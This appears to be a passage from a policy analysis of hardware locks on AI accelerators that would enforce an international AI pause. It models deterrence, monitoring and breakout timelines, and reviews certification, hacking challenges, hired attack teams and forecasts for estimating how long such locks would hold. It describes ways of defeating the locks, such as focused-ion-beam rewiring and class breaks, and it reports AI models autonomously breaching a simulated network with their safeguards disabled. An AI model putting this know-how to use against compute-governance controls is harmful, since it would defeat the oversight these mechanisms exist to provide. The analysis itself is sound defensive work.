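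That threshold comes from comparing what each country gains and pays. Gan gives mutual restraint a value of 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breakout 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If monitoring finds a violation at an average rate of $m$ per month, the chance of finding it within a window of $w$ months is $1-e^{-mw}$. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$mw \ge \ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0} \approx 0.383.$$

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. That limits $m$ to $1.5/27$, or about 0.056 findings a month, so $w$ must be at least $0.383/(1.5/27)$, or about 6.89 months. Even this much monitoring would catch only 32% of violations in time, which is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, although most attempts would still succeed.

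The result depends on several assumptions:

- Computing doubles every six months during the pause, and research speed rises with its square root.
- The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, which a pause cuts off as the gap closes.
- The leader's own opportunity to cheat gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond.
- A country that detects cheating can restart its research immediately.
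- Being overtaken is a decisive loss, although in Gan's example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first.
- The values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0, and the cost of monitoring, are illustrations with no data behind them.

How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. It lasts until about month 19 in the main example, but only until month 15 if restarting takes one month and month 11 if it takes two. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 32, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two countries could never reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

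If a good lock slowed the follower's secret project by the 42 days in the worked example, cooperation would last until about month 25 instead of month 19. This assumes the follower couldn't unlock its chips beforehand, and a class break would remove nearly all the benefit.

### Whether anyone would act

A visible breach helps only if other governments act on it, and the nuclear cases are not encouraging. North Korea's case reached the Security Council 62 days after the first notice, and the Council then did nothing. In the first 62 days of an AI breach, the state in the worked example would have completed about 27% of the forbidden run with a per-chip attack, or 70% with a class break.

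Forethought considers the most serious weakness in Plan A to be that the threat of punishment might not deter an American breach. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation if it strikes first. Under Plan A, the same fear might stop China from punishing a breach, because China would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The punishment would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheating state could quickly rebuild, and by then those might make up most of the economy. A president who didn't share the original fear of AI might decide that racing was better.

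*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) adds that the plan gives almost no procedure for deciding what to do between the first suspicion and mutual destruction. It also argues that a government might use the halt for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance if it thought its rival's economy depended more on AI chips than its own did.

In Gan's model, fear of AI can weaken the threat to race as well as strengthen it. The threat is believable only if a country that detects cheating would prefer racing to waiting. It would with the payoffs in the main example, but if a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's calibration scenario, the leader would rather let its rival advance, and the rival would know this. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after about six months. The window becomes too short after about ten months,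 so the agreement can hold for only about four.

Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically after a violation. This would solve the problem of hesitation, but it could also start a war by mistake, because a site can stop reporting for many innocent reasons, such as a broken cable.

The objection is weaker when the response is to lock chips rather than bomb them. A government that wants to stop a rival's chips only has to stop approving licences, which takes less resolve than an attack and is easy to reverse. The parties could go further and agree in advance that licences lapse unless inspectors have recently confirmed their access. The owner would lose some computing time in a false alarm. If 100,000 chips worth $3 billion last five years, each lost day would waste about $1.6 million of their value.

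Even then, governments would have little time. In the worked example, if they let the licences lapse on the first day and then spent two months deciding what else to do, they would have 69 days left with a per-chip attack and 28 with a class break.

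## Estimating defeat time before chips are deployed

Before governments sign an agreement that relies on a lock, they would want to know how long it will hold. They could look at certificates, offer prizes for breaking the lock, hire teams to attack it, or ask experts for forecasts. All these methods can expose a weak lock, and some can narrow parts of the estimate, but none can establish that a strong lock would hold off a state for two years.

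### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that guard cryptographic keys. It has four levels, with roughly these physical requirements:

- Level 1 requires only production-quality parts.
- Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible evidence.
- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that erases unprotected secrets when somebody opens a cover.
- Level 4 requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and erases unprotected secrets immediately.

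Laboratories that test devices against FIPS 140-3, the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, check that each device has the features its security level requires. The levels don't correspond to the hours or budget an attacker would need. The IBM 4758, a secure coprocessor, had reached the top level of an earlier version of the standard, but two Cambridge researchers defeated it through its software.

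The standard is also unsuitable for this purpose because it protects keys, and an accelerator can compute without its keys. To be useful for a governed chip, certification would have to test whether an intruder could extract a working accelerator.

### Attack-potential scores

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, comes closer to measuring effort. A laboratory attacks the product and gives each successful attack points for difficulty. The easiest successful attack determines the product's grade. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the points for small security chips.

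Evaluators score each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another chip by following written instructions. In terms of the five stages of defeat, the first score covers finding a flaw and making the attack reliable, and the second covers unlocking a single chip in the fleet.

Suppose a governed chip has a published design, a licence check in its silicon and a sealed enclosure. Engineers need three months and more than 100 chips to work out how to rewire the check with a focused ion beam. An expert can then unlock each chip in four hours, as in the worked example.

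| Factor | Assumption | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months, then four hours | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields, then one expert | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Published design | 0 | 0 |
| Sample chips | More than 100, then fewer than ten | 3 | 0 |
| Equipment | A machine costing over €200,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | | 20 | 13 |

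The chip's total of 33 points gives it the top grade, "High", which starts at 31. The lower grades are "Basic" from 16 points, "Enhanced-Basic" from 21 and "Moderate" from 25 (GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, 2026). Even so, a state with 200 workstations could unlock 100,000 of these chips in 83 days.

The points are too coarse to distinguish a short delay from a long one. Raising the work per chip from four hours to 40 adds one point, and raising it to 400 adds another two. In the worked example, if the state has no legacy chips, the same changes make the breakout about three and then nine times as long.

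The score for finding an attack is just as coarse. Any search longer than a month earns five points, and one longer than four months can earn six only if measurements justify the extrapolation. In a conference presentation, Slegers gives "6+ months" as the time for an attack at the 31-point limit. ENISA lets evaluators call an attack "not practical". It suggests a general threshold of three to five years because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in that time, but an AI agreement might have to last longer.

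Expertise and equipment account for 22 of the 33 points, and a state with good laboratories already has both. Keeping the design secret would add as many as nine points for the search, but a state that had helped design the chip or stolen the plans would already know the design.

The scheme also assumes that sample chips are hard to get. For a product made in the millions, evaluators treat an attack as impractical if finding it takes 2,000 samples. A state with 100,000 governed chips could ruin 2,000 and still have 98% of them.

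ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing when evaluating a new chip, and says that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months on the attack. The Infineon chip that Tarnovsky broke had been certified. A state project with 300 specialists would put in three person-months of work in a morning. Its progress wouldn't grow in proportion to its staff, but it could continue for years.

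Still, a certificate can rule out many low-effort attacks, and the scoring penalises some class breaks. If finding an attack reveals a master key that every chip shares, the evaluators award no points for repeating it, so the chip in the example would score 20 instead of 33 and drop to "Basic".

A grade would be more useful for an AI agreement if it included measurements. Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for flexHEG, including "resistance to invasive attacks", but do not specify how much work such an attack should take. Negotiators could require that defeating the mechanism take at least 150 hours of skilled work per chip, roughly enough to hold off the state in the worked example for two years.

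### The RP2350 challenge

A public challenge lets outsiders try attacks that a certification laboratory might not. Raspberry Pi, a maker of small, cheap computers, ran one for its RP2350, a chip that sells for about a dollar and goes into other companies' devices. The chip has circuits meant to detect attempts to disturb its operation, and it can refuse to run software that lacks the right signature.

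In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, and the company then extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. Its paper *Security through transparency* reports that the company received four valid entries and paid the full $20,000 for each.

All four attacks needed physical access to the chip. One of the winners, Marius Muench, described his attack as a "multi-month project" with many dead ends. Another winner built his own laser equipment on a limited budget. A team from the security company IOActive used a focused ion beam to read pairs of memory cells, though the team could not yet fully separate the two values in each pair.

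If Raspberry Pi had stopped after the first month, the chip would have looked secure. The extra time probably mattered, and the larger prize may have too. But chance could also explain why nobody broke the chip in the first month. If breaks arrived at random at a constant rate, with four expected over five months, there would be about a 45% chance of none in the first month.

Besides learning that its chip could be broken, the company lowered its estimates of how well the detection circuits worked, how hard it was to disturb a chip several times in a row, and how much a laser attack cost. A designer of chip mechanisms would have to make the same kinds of judgement, and this competent manufacturer had been too optimistic about all three.

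Raspberry Pi had a revised chip ready in July 2025. *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says that it fixed every security flaw found during the challenge except the one in the memory, for which the company planned to publish advice on storing secrets more safely. The company withdrew its remaining stock of the old version, but it had already sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and other companies had built the chip into their products. Owners could avoid only some of the attacks by changing settings. If the same happened with governed AI accelerators, inspectors would have to replace chips already in use.

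The second challenge asked for a way to recover an encryption key by measuring the chip's power use. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months, so the company removed one layer of protection to make the task easier and moved the deadline to 31 October 2026. The prize stayed at $20,000, which one reader called "way too low" to attract people with the necessary skills. A state that wanted to free a $3 billion fleet would have a much stronger incentive, so the lack of a winner is weak evidence about what a state could do.

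### Hired attack teams

Governments could also hire specialists to attack a chip and pay them whether or not they succeed. These teams can work from confidential plans and report partial results, which most prizes don't reward.

Security tests can also miss serious flaws. Raspberry Pi tested the RP2350's security with two well-known specialists, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, before launching the chip, according to the company's *Can you hack our new chip*. The chip still went on sale with serious flaws. Raspberry Pi also commissioned Roth's team, Hextree, which found another attack and showed that the detection circuits missed too many disturbances. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack and the four prize-winning ones. All five worked despite protections designed to stop such attacks.

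Hired teams would be most useful for measuring how much work it takes to unlock each chip. Governments could show a team a known flaw, ask it to unlock 50 chips, and record how many hours it took and how many chips were lost. Certification laboratories do something similar with "open samples", which have some protections switched off so that evaluators can study the others more quickly.

If the team unlocked all 50 chips in such a trial without ruining any, the governments could be 95% confident that the method ruins fewer than about 6% of chips. If it ruined 6%, the run in the worked example would take 134 days instead of 129. The trial would not show how long a state would need to find its own flaw, or whether the state could find a faster method.

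### Structured forecasts

Governments may have to rely on expert judgement to estimate how long the search for a way to defeat a mechanism would take. In a structured forecast, experts give estimates privately, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on similar questions with known answers. Raspberry Pi's challenges could supply a few such questions. For example, in January 2026 experts could have estimated the chance that somebody would win the second challenge by the end of October.

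The experts should give probabilities, because an average can hide important disagreement. If half of them expect a state to find a flaw in six months and the other half expect it to take six years, the average is three and a quarter years, which none of them expects. A government that needs at least a year of delay should conclude that the chance of getting it is about even.

The experts should also give separate estimates for the search, the work per chip, and the share of chips ruined. Otherwise, one expert might give the time to unlock the first chip while another gives the time to unlock the whole fleet.

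Petrie and Aarne expect that states could compromise the best current enclosures, but don't say how long this would take. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Their estimate covers development time, not how long the mechanism would withstand attack. O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy to list open research questions. A similar group could produce a numerical forecast of defeat time.

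Its members would have little direct experience to draw on. People who attack chips for intelligence agencies know the most about what states can do, but they usually can't discuss it, and their governments might prefer rivals to overestimate the security of a mechanism that the agency can already defeat.

### Ten failed teams

Suppose governments hire ten teams to attack a governed chip for six months each, and all ten fail. How much should 60 team-months of failed attacks reassure the governments?

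Assume that each team has the same constant chance $\lambda$ of success per month and that the teams work independently. The chance that all ten fail is then $e^{-60\lambda}$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest value of $\lambda$ that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{60} \approx \frac{3}{60} = 0.05 \text{ breaks per team-month}.$$

A state with 50 equally good teams would find a break after $1/(50 \times 0.05) = 0.4$ months on average, or about 12 days. So the test can't rule out that a state would find a break within two weeks.

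The true chance could be much lower than this limit, but even then the result may not be comforting.

| True chance of a break per team-month | Chance that all ten test teams fail | Average search by 50 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.4 months |
| 0.01 | 55% | 2 months |
| 0.005 | 74% | 4 months |
| 0.001 | 94% | 20 months |

A lock that 50 teams would break in four months would pass the test about three times out of four.

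To be 95% confident that a state's 50 teams would need at least a year on average to defeat a mechanism, governments would need 1,800 team-months of testing in which no team defeats it, such as 300 teams working for six months. At an assumed $100,000 per team per month, this would cost $180 million, which is affordable next to a $3 billion chip fleet. Finding 300 good teams might be harder. An average of a year is also a weak guarantee, because under the same assumptions the state would have a 39% chance of success within the first six months.

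These calculations assume that a team is as likely to succeed in its first week as in its sixth month, which is unrealistic because teams have to buy equipment and learn how the chip works. If no team could break the chip in less than nine months, ten teams would be certain to fail in six months, and their failures would reveal nothing. The state's 50 teams would then need at least nine months, not 12 days. A team's chance of success could also fall over time as it runs out of promising ideas.

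The teams are also unlikely to be independent, because they read the same papers and use similar machines. In the extreme case where all ten try the same things in the same order, they provide only six team-months of evidence, and the limit rises to 0.5 breaks a month. Fifty more copies of the same team would be no faster than one, so the state would need two months on average at that limit. Governments could learn more from a test by choosing teams with different skills and asking some to avoid the obvious approaches.

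Probably the most dangerous assumption is that the state's teams are no better than the testers. A state may hold stolen plans or unpublished methods, and it may have planted the flaw it exploits.

### What AI does to the estimate

AI can shorten the search for software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

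Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions were favourable because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A state with its own model, or a stolen one, could also switch off the safeguards.

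The test involved a company network, so it bears most directly on the theft of signing keys, source code or chip designs from the organisations that hold them. It is less direct evidence of an AI's ability to find mistakes in small, carefully checked firmware. A guarantee processor might also be simple enough for its designers to remove nearly all software flaws, leaving few for an AI to find.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". Forecasters estimating defeat time several years ahead would face the same difficulty, because they would have to guess how good the attackers' AI will be.

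Defenders can use the same tools. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argued that AI would still help attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By September 2026, there had been no comparable rise in attacks.

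Chip designers have an advantage over most defenders because they can search for flaws before anyone installs the chip. Suppose AI makes every team ten times as productive. If the ten test teams use it, their 60 team-months count as 600, and the upper limit on the break rate falls to 0.005 per team-month of work at the old speed. The state's 50 teams also work ten times as fast, so at that limit they still need 0.4 months on average, and the test is as informative as it was without AI.

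The testers' advantage from having faster AI fades after a chip is made. If the state had the faster AI and the testers lacked it, the average at the limit would fall to 0.04 months, or a little over a day. A governed chip made in 2027 might have to resist attacks that use 2032 models, and nobody can rewrite its permanent circuits. Governments would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever much better models appeared, and plan how to replace chips that failed. An agreement that stopped AI progress would also stop the attackers' tools from improving, unless a state secretly built better ones.

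AI helps less with the physical work. It can help engineers interpret microscope images or plan where to cut, but people still have to open each enclosure and put each chip in a machine. In the worked example, the search after the breach took a year, and the forbidden run ended on day 494. If AI cut the search to five weeks, the run would end on about day 164. Eliminating the search would save only another five weeks, because the workstations would still have to process the fleet. If AI found a class break instead, the state could skip the workstations.
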